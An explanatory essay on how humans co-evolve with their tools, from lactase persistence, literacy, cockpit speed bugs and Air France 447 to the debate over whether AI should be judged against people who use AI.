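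The variant spreads especially slowly at the start. It takes 92 generations to rise from one copy in 10,000 to 1%, and another 46 generations, nearly 1,300 years, to reach 9%. A variant can therefore be useful for thousands of years before archaeologists have much chance of finding it. The team's own estimate for all regions together is well below 5%, at 1.1% to 1.7% a generation, and at that rate the rise from 1% to 50% would take roughly 7,600 to 11,700 years.

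So we should expect a long delay even if the textbook story is true. Other results count more heavily against it. Milk use did not start low and rise as the variant spread, and differences in milk use across places and periods explained the DNA evidence no better than constant selection did. Among modern Britons in a large health database, 92% of people without the variant mainly use ordinary cow's milk, compared with 93% of those with it, and the variant makes no meaningful difference to how long they live or how many children they have. People in China, where the variant is rare, now drink over 25 times as much milk as they did 50 years ago. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, mentions the Mongolian steppe as another place where milk drinking is widespread and lactose tolerance has never been common.

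Evershed and colleagues propose that the gene variant that lets adults digest lactose mattered during famine and disease. A healthy adult who can't digest lactose gets cramps or diarrhoea at worst. Diarrhoea can kill somebody who is starving or already ill, and people drink fresh milk in a famine because they have eaten everything else. The DNA data were 689 times more probable if selection followed swings in population, a stand-in for famine, than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed the density of settlement, a stand-in for disease.

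These measures are indirect, and a model in which selection varied with sunlight also did better than one with constant selection. That is consistent with an older theory that milk made up for a lack of vitamin D in the north. The negative result for milk use is strong but not conclusive. In simulations where milk use did drive selection, and with at least as many copies of the variant as in the real data, the method detected the effect 81% of the time.

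If the team is right, the textbook example of co-evolution meets only half of the definition. Dairy farming changed the genes, because the variant would have had no use without it, but there is little sign that the genes then changed dairy farming. The adaptation also involved a good deal of suffering. Europeans as a population adapted to milk over thousands of years because people without the variant died in famines and epidemics that their neighbours survived.

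### Learning to read

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time very few people could read, so natural selection has had no chance to adapt us to it. Learning to read nevertheless changes the brain. *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (Dehaene et al., 2010) reports brain scans of 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. In better readers, a patch on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere responded more strongly to writing. Their visual areas also responded more strongly to other images, and a region that processes speech sounds responded more strongly to speech. Most of these differences also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

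The team reported a small downside, a slightly weaker response to faces in the patch of cortex that had come to handle writing. That result has not held up well. *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (Hervais-Adelman et al., 2019) found no such loss in brain scans of a larger group in India with varying degrees of literacy. Both experiments compared different people, who may also have differed in schooling, health or income. Still, the main result is much firmer than anything inferred from the fossil record, because researchers can scan the brains of living readers.

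Children do not inherit the brain changes that come from learning to read. A child of two professors has to learn to read like any other child, and a country that closed its schools for two generations would have few readers left, even if the grandparents had been literate.

### Three speeds

People have changed in response to their tools at three very different speeds. Genetic changes take thousands of years. Learning takes a person months or years. Institutions, such as schools, laws and ways of organising work, usually take decades, or a century or two, to change.

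Literacy shows how much faster teaching can spread a skill than natural selection can spread a gene. Historians estimate that about 12% of the world's adults could read in 1820, and well over 80% can now. Schooling produced that increase in about seven generations. In that time, a gene with the 5% advantage of the milk example would rise in frequency from 1% to 1.4%.

Institutions can be slow to change even when a tool is plainly better. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories took up the electric motor. Power stations were selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1900 motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had replaced buildings laid out around a central steam engine and its belts.

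We can ignore genetic change in the case of AI because ChatGPT reached the public only in November 2022, about a seventh of a generation ago. Co-evolution with AI must therefore mean that people learn and institutions adjust, and both now have to keep up with companies that release new models several times a year. If a school redesigns its exams around this year's models, its pupils will be using different ones before the first class takes those exams.

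### Philosophies of the toolmaker

The French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan argued in *Gesture and Speech* (1964–65) that human evolution began with upright walking, which freed the hands for tools and the face for speech, and that the brain grew afterwards. In his account, people then moved one function after another out of the body. Blades took over cutting from the teeth, animals and engines took over from muscle, and writing took over part of memory. He expected machines to take over part of thought, and wondered whether humans might end up toothless and lying down, pressing buttons with what was left of their forelimbs.

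His order of events has held up well, but one of his main pieces of evidence has been reinterpreted. In 1959 Louis Leakey attributed the stone tools at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania to the species of a heavy-jawed skull he named *Zinjanthropus*. A year later a more dexterous-looking hand was found nearby, and researchers reattributed the tools to its species, *Homo habilis*, the "handy man". They now classify *Zinjanthropus* as *Paranthropus*, the genus whose tooth lay among the tools at Nyayanga.

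The philosopher Bernard Stiegler extended Leroi-Gourhan's argument in *Technics and Time* (1994). He held that humans have memory in their tools as well as in their genes and nervous systems, because a worked flint preserves its maker's technique for people who never met him. In his view, humans and tools made each other, rather than humans existing first and inventing tools later. The idea of tools as memory fits writing very well. How well it fits the first two million years of toolmaking depends on whether hominins kept reinventing the flake, the question Braun raised at Namorotukunan. If they did, the old flakes were not serving as anyone's memory. Stiegler's admirers also need to explain why chimpanzees and capuchins have used stone tools without undergoing a similar change.

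In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), the philosopher Andy Clark claimed that human brains naturally merge with tools. He pointed to their unusual adaptability and to the length of human childhood, and argued that a person using a pencil can count as a cyborg without any implant. The reading experiments are probably the best support for his claim. They also show how much outside help the merger needs, since few children learn to read without years of patient teaching. Tools that people absorb easily can still be bad for them, and Clark devoted a chapter to what might go wrong, including intrusion, overload and loss of control.

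### Do tools evolve, or do people choose them?

Edward Lee, an engineer who wrote *The Coevolution* (2020), thinks designers overestimate their own role. In his essay *Are We Losing Control?* he calls the belief that someone deliberately chose every feature of a technology "digital creationism". After 40 years of writing software, he sees engineers as agents of mutation. The programming languages, libraries and search engines they work with shape the result more than their decisions do, and users then determine what survives. Facebook and its users, for example, change each other. Lee borrows an example from the philosopher Alain, who wrote that builders of Breton fishing boats copy the ones that come back, so the sea in effect determines their design.

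Polynesian canoes provide some evidence of selection. Rogers and Ehrlich (2008), in *Natural Selection and Cultural Rates of Change*, compared canoes from different islands and found that features affecting performance had changed more slowly than decoration. Selection would produce this pattern because a bad hull can drown its crew, while decoration doesn't affect their survival. But careful builders would also produce it if they kept good hull designs and varied the carving freely.

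Tools can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection even though people do much of the selecting by choice. A country's smartphone habits come from individual decisions to get a phone, though nobody chose the overall pattern. Policy depends on whether people can also choose together, and Lee is gloomy about this. "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have," he writes. He accepts that incentives, penalties and public education can nudge technology, but thinks outlawing particular developments won't work.

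Lee's main example is privacy law, which has given us annoying pop-ups and little privacy. Weak enforcement would explain that just as well as co-evolution does. And some bans have worked. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and production collapsed. The last country selling leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. In both cases substitutes existed and giving up the old product cost most countries little, which may not be true of AI. Still, these examples refute the claim that people never had control. Lee could still make the more reasonable claim that control is partial and usually late.

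### From slow, passive tools to fast, active ones

This history is biased towards good outcomes because the people who tell it descend from the survivors. The milk drinkers who died in famines left fewer descendants, and *Paranthropus* left none. The history may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when tools are fast and can act by themselves.

Dependence is one pattern that looks likely to carry over to AI. Humans can no longer live without tools of some kind, and most of us would do badly on raw food. Depending on a hearth is fairly safe because it has no goals of its own, and people can learn to guard against its worst failures, which are going out and burning the house down.

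Cattle are the closest thing in this history to an active tool. They have wants of their own, resist people and occasionally kill them, yet herders have kept control of them for some ten thousand years. They did so largely by deciding which animals would breed, so that each generation suited its owners a little better. This is a hopeful precedent for AI as long as people go on deciding which systems get copied. But Hendrycks expects competition to take that decision away from people, and AI systems, unlike cattle, can help design their successors.

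## The case for treating a person and their tools as one system

The people who first argued for this view wanted more out of the computers of their day. One of the most influential was J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who would soon run the Pentagon's funding of computer research. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) took its model from the fig tree, which can't reproduce without a particular insect, whose larvae can't eat without the tree. Licklider hoped to couple people and computers just as tightly, though he expected machines to outgrow the partnership.

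His evidence came from 1957, when he tracked what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent hours converting six sets of measurements of speech heard through noise into comparable form, and then a few seconds learning what he needed to know. If a computer had done all this preparation instantly, he could have fitted nearly seven times as much real thinking into a day. Doing it ten times as fast would have cut 100 hours of work to 23.5. One man timing himself is thin evidence, as he admitted. These sums also leave out his more interesting finding, that he had been choosing problems largely by how much clerical work they involved. This embarrassed him, and it means that a computer that took over this work would also have changed which problems he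 attempted.

Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and waits until next week, when the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer, but the battle is already over. Doubling the computer's speed would save less than three minutes, so the useful improvements were to the connection between person and computer, such as better displays, better programming languages and computers that several people could use at once.

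Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. This makes the partnership less secure than the fig tree's, because the insect will never be able to replace the tree. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily important thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider concluded that this left about five years to build the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He was sure that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". So one can agree with Good about where machines are heading and still think we should assess person and computer together now.

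Douglas Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to redesign the user's habits along with the machine. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he treated a trained person and their artefacts, language and methods as one system, which he called H-LAM/T, for "Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained".

His best argument for putting all of these together uses an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that copies any passage the writer runs it over. At first it only saves retyping. But a writer who can rearrange drafts easily can begin by writing down thoughts in any order, and can keep more elaborate files because updating them is easy. With those files, the writer can take on work that was previously too complicated. A test of typing speed would not measure most of this gain, and a writer who kept to the old way of composing would never get it. Factory owners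 likewise benefited from the electric motor only after they had rebuilt their factories around it.

Engelbart also tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slower and less precise, and it got larger when the writer hurried. He asked how commerce, government and careful argument would have developed if people had never had a better pen. The experiment shows only that an awkward tool makes handwriting worse, and any wider effect on society is conjecture. His bolder conclusion was that better tools and methods leave a person's native intelligence unchanged, and that the extra intelligence belongs to the whole system.

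### How a cockpit remembers

An airline crew and their instruments can be treated as one system. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and qualified pilot, watched crews from inside the cockpit on more than 100 airline flights. His paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how the crew of an MD-80 jet keep track of a few numbers as they descend to land.

An airliner's wings are designed for fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extend slats from the front of the wings and flaps from the back, in stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, and a plane that flies slower comes too close to a stall, in which the wings no longer hold it up. The crew can't avoid this by extending everything early, because at high speed the air puts too much load on the flaps. So they need to know the right speed for each stage, which depends on the plane's weight.

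About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is little else to do, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display, 121,600 pounds in Hutchins's example. This pilot turns a booklet of printed cards to the one for 122,000 pounds and posts it where both pilots can see it. The card lists the minimum speed for each wing setting, from 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted to 177 with the slats out, and down to a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at their last setting. The pilot reads the speeds aloud, and both pilots mark the main ones by sliding small markers, called speed bugs, around the edges of their own airspeed dials.

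As the plane slows, the needle moves round the dial towards the first marker. The pilot flying no longer has to recall the number 227 or read it. When the needle nears the marker, this pilot calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the flap lever. Near the ground, the pilot who is not flying must call out if the speed is more than five knots off target. An orange marker shows the target speed, and its base happens to be about ten knots wide, so this pilot only has to see whether the needle points at any part of it. An engineer who had specified a similar dial for Boeing told Hutchins that the specification did not fix that width.

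The cockpit therefore holds the speeds in several places:

| Where | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The booklet | Speeds for every weight | The life of the aeroplane |
| The open page | The weight the crew chose, and its speeds | This approach |
| The markers on both dials | The main speeds for this landing | This approach |
| Spoken words | A speed to set, or an error to correct | A moment |
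| The pilots' heads | What each marker means, and numbers on their way from card to dial | Years for the meanings, unknown for the numbers |

A psychologist would learn little about whether these pilots will land safely by testing how well they recall the speeds, since a pilot can forget the number 227 without harm. Hutchins points out that the markers do nothing to improve a pilot's memory, though people often call them a memory aid. The pilot sees whether the needle is close to a marker instead of remembering and comparing numbers. The pilots are still essential, because a marker is useless to anyone who has not learned what to do when the needle reaches it, and a pilot who swaps two digits while copying a speed will put the marker in the wrong place.

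Hutchins gives a stylised account based on an airline's manual, and he did not compare crews with and without markers. When he says that a cockpit "remembers", he means that the system creates a record, keeps it and later uses it to guide action, which is a definite claim even though the word may be figurative. A more practical worry is that the extra copies protect the crew against one pilot's slip, but not against a mistake that all the copies share. If the weight display is wrong, the card, the spoken words and both dials will all give the same wrong speeds.

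### Dividing the work

An obvious way to design such a system is to give each part the work it does best. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed which tasks suited people and which suited machines, in a report on American air traffic control. They judged people better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly and precisely, doing routine work, storing information briefly, deducing, calculating and doing many things at once.

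Much of the human column in Fitts's list now looks dated. Updating it would not fix a second fault, which is that the list treats a job as a set of separate tasks, so that a machine can take over one and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers who study automation call this the substitution myth. Suppose that an airline installs a computer that sets the speed markers automatically. The dials show the same speeds, but nobody has read them aloud or thought about the plane's weight, and the crew now have to check the computer. Even a routine rule can serve more than one purpose. Airlines have one pilot call for the flaps and the other move the lever, probably so that the pilot flying can keep both hands on the controls. Hutchins noticed that the rule also gives the crew a second check on the speed.

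In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, whose complaint about the computer advisers of the 1980s appeared earlier, first ask whether people and machines together keep control of a situation, and then what each contributes. They draw the system's boundary to suit the purpose of the analysis, and include anything that affects performance and that the system can control. An icy road is part of the surroundings for a driver and a car, but part of the system for a highway authority with gritting lorries. This approach is sensible, though it gives analysts some room to exclude the people who are paying them from the system they study.

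Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, complained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that dividing tasks by Fitts's method ignores how person and computer fit together, and how the person is to stay skilled and motivated. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers often consider operators unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Most of these tasks involve watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

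Monitoring an automatic system is hard. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An operator also can't check a computer's decisions in real time when it makes them faster, and from more information, than a person can handle. And an automatic controller can mask a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

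Taking over is harder still. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who spends long periods watching can become like an inexperienced one. Manual operators used to come in a quarter to half an hour before taking control to get a feel for the plant's current state, which an operator taking over from automation lacks. That operator also takes over only when something has gone wrong and more skill than usual is needed. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs help, may require the most spending on training.

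Her paper refutes the assumption that automating part of a job makes the remainder easier, but it doesn't show that automation usually does harm. It is a short argument from other people's research, with few numbers. Two researchers she cites found that people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex simulated cockpit. She wanted an automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, and thought that nobody should build a plant where this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to training, procedures and design. Engineers use all of these to control the variability of human performance, but few such measures would work if people did not vary what they do.

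### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, recovered the plane's flight recorders from the seabed two years later. Its *Final Report* (2012) reconstructs the end of the flight almost second by second.

The captain left two co-pilots in charge of the cockpit. About eight minutes later, at 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the flight computers switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The co-pilot at the controls moved his stick from side to side almost as far as it would go, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague told him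 several times to descend.

The left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds, but by then the plane had climbed and slowed and was approaching a stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the co-pilot kept raising the nose. It stopped at about the time the captain returned, because the computers were now treating all the measured speeds as invalid. The plane was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. About half a minute later the co-pilot lowered the nose, which is how a pilot begins to recover from a stall. The speeds became valid, and the warning started again. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected.

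Someone who assessed the autopilot and the pilots separately beforehand would not have predicted the crash. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, when its speed readings disagreed. The pilots held valid licences, and all three had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. Yet the BEA concluded that the crew never connected the loss of their speed readings with the procedure for it, and never recognised the stall.

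An analyst of the joint system asks what the cockpit showed the crew at each moment and which action that made look right. Near the end, the alarm stopped when the crew raised the nose and sounded when they lowered it. Having several speed displays did not protect them, because ice could affect all the probes the displays relied on, much as a wrong weight would mislead both of Hutchins's pilots. Bainbridge's ironies are easy to find too, since the crew had to take over without notice when flying by hand was hardest. The co-pilot's wild sideways movements resemble the actions of her operator who sets the plant swinging. But it is easy to fit a theory to an accident afterwards, and the altered response of the controls may explain those movements as well as rusty skills do.

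Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and flown on safely, so the design did not make a crash inevitable. The co-pilot should not have pulled the stick back, but saying so is nearly useless to an airline, which can't prevent mistakes by telling its pilots not to make them. The BEA made 41 recommendations, on subjects including training, simulators, certification, cockpit design and how airlines report incidents.

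### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a stronger claim in the philosophy paper *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, so he looks up the address there. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, and that his belief was in the notebook.

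The case for treating a person and their tools as one system relies on what philosophers call the parity principle. Something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking when done inside the head. For example, a player of the computer game Tetris can turn a falling shape on the screen by pressing a button, which takes about 300 milliseconds, while turning it in the imagination takes about a second. Players press the button partly to find out where the shape will fit. By the parity principle, pressing it is then part of their thinking.

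Clark and Chalmers set conditions for what counts as part of a person's mind, because the principle alone might seem to include every book in the library. Otto's notebook meets them because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they were less sure this condition was necessary.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied, most fully in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), that this argument confuses being connected to a process with being part of it. In their parody of Clark's reasoning, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also proposed marks of real thinking. Words in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on it, whereas thoughts, they hold, have meaning without such agreement. Human memory also shows characteristic patterns,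 such as better recall of the first and last items on a list, which a notebook lacks.

Clark answered that no single neuron thinks that two and two make four either. The question is whether the pencil belongs to a larger system that does the thinking, as a neuron does. He added that a Martian whose memory worked quite differently from ours would still have a memory. These replies answer the joke and weaken the argument from habits, but they leave open which connections are close enough to count. Critics such as Robert Rupert think we can explain everything Otto does by saying that his mind depends heavily on a notebook outside it. Other defenders of the extended mind, including John Sutton and Richard Menary, put less weight on parity and argue that tools matter because they differ from brains. This argument fits the cockpit better. The markers there are useful because, unlike a pilot's memory,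 they don't fade while the pilot is busy.

Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that people have always thought with the help of things outside their heads, and that the fear of AI making us stupid comes partly from picturing the mind as shut inside the brain. He also wants people to learn when to trust these systems, which he calls extended cognitive hygiene. This is good advice, but the more carefully people check a chatbot's answers, the less the chatbot resembles Clark's original example, Otto's notebook. Otto could trust his notebook automatically because he had written it himself, but users would be wrong to trust a chatbot that way, because it produces sentences they have never seen, some of them false.

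The dispute has some practical consequences. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, for example, stealing it is more like injuring him than like ordinary theft. But engineers and hospitals can assess a joint system without settling the dispute. If Otto leaves his notebook on a train, Clark and Adams will disagree about whether he has lost some of his beliefs, but both will expect him to miss the exhibition.

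An assessor needs only the more modest claim that performance depends on how the person and tool are coupled. In the invented radiology example, the radiologist scores 70% alone and the program 80%, but their joint result could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, depending on which one the radiologist follows when they disagree. If the radiologist always follows the program, the joint result is 80%, and testing the program alone would have been enough.

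## The case for comparing AI with people who use AI

Tests of AI against people usually bar the people from using AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think AI should instead be compared with people who use it. They focus more on power, the ability to modify one's environment, than on intelligence, which they consider too ill-defined to compare across species. People today have much the same brains as people who lived before farming, but they can dam rivers and warm the planet because they have more knowledge and better tools. AI is another tool, so when it improves, its users become more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is not, in any useful sense, "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI".

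"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet, and it predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. It rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species. In the future it describes, people and organisations keep control, and controlling AI makes up a growing share of everybody's job.

Tools made people powerful, but the power didn't always go to the person using the tool. A weaver at a power loom made far more cloth than a weaver at home, but the mill owner decided what happened to it. Another difficulty, raised in the 2026 critique *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that people needed intelligence to invent the tools. Powerful people can't do much to raise their own intelligence, so they hire physicists, and an AI could hire both people and other AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that no single mind invented the dam,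 and that knowledge builds up over generations of trial and error. That is a good answer to anyone who expects an AI to work everything out quickly, but it is weaker if many copies of an AI can run their own trials.

### Two predictions

Computers already beat everyone at chess, so anyone making this argument needs a reason to think that other work is different. Narayanan argues in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, that most tasks aren't like chess. He sorts the limits on human ability into three kinds: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and gaps in knowledge, as in medical research. Faster thinking helps most in chess and less in medical research, where somebody still has to give a drug to patients and wait.

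For some tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that people are already close to the best that anyone could do, because chance sets the limit. They call what remains "irreducible error". The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, shows what this would mean. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is:

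p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

A forecaster's average squared error is p(1 − p), which nobody can avoid, plus (f − p)², where p is the true probability and f is the forecast. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, the unavoidable error is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% will score 0.22 on average, and a perfect AI could reduce that error by less than 5%. The same AI would reduce the error by 43% for a forecaster who says 30% and scores 0.37. Narayanan and Kapoor expect trained forecasters to be like the one who says 60%.

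On this basis, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They have in mind "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

An AI would not refute the predictions by forecasting better than the average member of the public, since it has to beat a trained team, or by changing somebody's mind about tax policy, since it has to persuade people to act against their own interests. But the predictions have no deadline, and "meaningfully" leaves room for argument about any narrow win. They are also a strange test of the essay's main claim, because the forecasters in the comparison have simple tools rather than the AI they compete against. If the AI beat them, Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that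 a team using that AI would do as well.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. The group, which is also behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, argues that the apparent upper limit has moved before. Somebody writing in 1980 would have placed it at professional pundits, in 2010 at "superforecasters" (the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified), and in 2020 at teams of superforecasters. The group grants that forecasting is a well-chosen example, where the room for improvement may be small.

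The formula helps to show what they disagree about. Its p depends on what the forecaster could know. A candidate may have a 70% chance of winning an election according to someone with the opinion polls, and a 95% chance according to someone who knows how every voter intends to vote. A better-informed forecaster can therefore reduce error that looked irreducible. Narayanan's favourite comparison is with weather, where chaos rules out a precise forecast a year ahead, but meteorologists started far from that limit. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) estimated that forecasts had gained about a day of useful range per decade. *AI is Not Normal Technology* asserts that evidence is already falsifying both predictions.

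### What deferring to the machine proves

Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", because intelligence has no single scale. AI Futures Project answers with a 2017 spoof paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either. Whether a long thin snake is larger than a person depends on how one measures it, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Likewise, Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

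Another example in the spoof is that a person standing on a train is larger than the train. This is a fair criticism of the idea that people using AI always do better than AI alone, though the comparison isn't exact, because adding a person can make an AI's results worse but can't make a train smaller. The invented radiologist, for instance, scored 77% with a program that scored 80% on its own.

A simpler objection is that the claim is "approximately true by construction", as *AI is Not Normal Technology* puts it, because someone with access to an AI can always copy its answer. The radiologist could have scored 80% that way, and if next year's program is right 99% of the time, so is anyone who copies it. In theory, then, the pair can never do worse than the AI, however good the AI becomes and however little the person knows. Since the claim would hold however far AI advances, we can't use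 it to predict how far AI will advance.

The claim is trivial unless it means that people add something to the AI's answer. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a person "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI", but they expect most other work to be different. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they also acknowledge that their worldview is "almost tautological", though they were referring to treating AI like other technologies, not to this comparison.

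Even in theory, the guarantee holds only if the person defers at the right times and loses nothing by doing so. A trader who reads each order before a program sends it will lose to a rival whose program doesn't wait. If the trader stops reading the orders, the two programs are equally fast, but it is hard to see what the trader still controls. This is a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which started from power. Their best reply is that people can defer about means and still choose the ends. For example, a minister who accepts everything the engineers say about a bridge still decides whether to build it.

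### Superhuman at what?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that calling a system superhuman because it outperforms people at tasks reduces being human to performing tasks efficiently. These systems do not care about anyone or take responsibility for anything. She fears that people who describe AI this way will come to see themselves as slow machines, and that employers will treat them as such.

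Her point weakens "humans versus machines" as a way of measuring AI, since nobody calls a crane superhuman for lifting more than a docker. But it doesn't address the fear of losing control, because the argument that AI could be a rival doesn't assume that AI cares about anything.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) mock writers who treat artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can) as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. In a 2025 article in *Science* with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, they had argued that large AI models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, are ways for people to use what other people know. A market price sums up the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers, but it is odd to ask whether the price of tin is cleverer than a tin merchant. On this view,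 it is nearly as odd to ask whether a language model is cleverer than its user.

This fits a chatbot that summarises what people have written better than it fits an agent that books, buys and deletes things. It also isn't especially reassuring, because a tin merchant can't set the price of tin, and many people have been at the mercy of a bureaucracy that no one person in it could stop.

### The worker as crane operator

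Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He compared knowledge workers to crane operators. The machine does the heavy lifting, and the person's job becomes understanding and controlling it.

Part of his evidence is that AI agents have become much more capable without becoming much more reliable. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A reliable agent, in his sense, gets the same result each time, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell whether it has succeeded, and fails in ways that people can undo.

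His example is an agent with 70% accuracy. If it always succeeds at the same 70 tasks out of 100, a firm can give it those 70 and keep the rest. If it instead has a 70% chance of success on every attempt at any task, the chance that it does the same daily job for ten days without failing is less than 3%. Both kinds of agent get the same score on the benchmarks his team looked at. The starting reliability scores also matter, because a rise from 90% to 95% halves the failures, while a rise from 50% to 55% cuts them by only a tenth.

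Narayanan says that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes have serious consequences, and running without a person. This explains why a hospital or a bank would keep people in charge today. The limit will last only if agents' reliability continues to lag, and he hopes it won't.

Narayanan's other evidence is that writing code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's job. The rest was deciding what to build and delivering something the engineer can answer for. If AI wrote the code instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would finish in two-thirds of the time, making them 1.5 times as productive rather than ten times. This is Licklider's calculation with different proportions. It holds only while AI can't do the deciding and delivering. Narayanan thinks it can't, because AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer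 can check.

Unlike a crane, which doesn't decide what to lift, an agent may choose many of its own steps. One reader of the keynote also noticed that a crane operator has regular training, a licence and an employer with insurance, none of which anyone needs to run an agent. Since the 1990s, some container ports have moved their stacks with cranes that have no operator in the cab.

Narayanan ended with a vision of "co-superintelligence", in which people using AI stay ahead of AI acting alone. He described the two as being in a race and said he thinks "we can ensure" that people win it, though he allows that this may become impossible in some distant future. His claim is more modest than the essay's claim that AI could never in any useful sense be more intelligent than people using AI, which would mean that people could not lose.

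### Building AI for the pair

Whether people add anything to AI depends partly on what companies build. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson imagines an inventor in ancient Greece automating all the work of the time, such as herding sheep and making pots. The Greeks would have had much more leisure, but still no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the gains since then came from doing things that nobody could do before. He also argues that augmenting workers leaves them with bargaining power, because employers still need them, whereas automation makes them dependent on whoever owns the machines. The trap is that people who have lost economic and political power can no longer change course. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, managers and governments all favour automation too much, and points out that the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital.

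The same technology can augment some workers and replace others. Cranes and shipping containers greatly augmented the port workers who stayed, but most of the other dockers lost their jobs. An employer who needs one augmented worker in place of ten does not have to bargain with the other nine.

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (October 2026), Unger and Narayanan propose research that would push AI towards collaboration with people. They want "white-box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and doubts as they work, so that a person can step in halfway. The main obstacle is a lack of data on how work gets done. A model that learns from a thousand Renaissance paintings, without the sketches and revisions, may produce a similar picture but can't guide anyone through painting one. Public code repositories record every change programmers make, but law, medicine and many sciences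 have no comparable records. Unger and Narayanan imagine coding agents that produce only finished programs in machine code. Engineers could not read or correct the work, and the agents would replace them instead of helping them.

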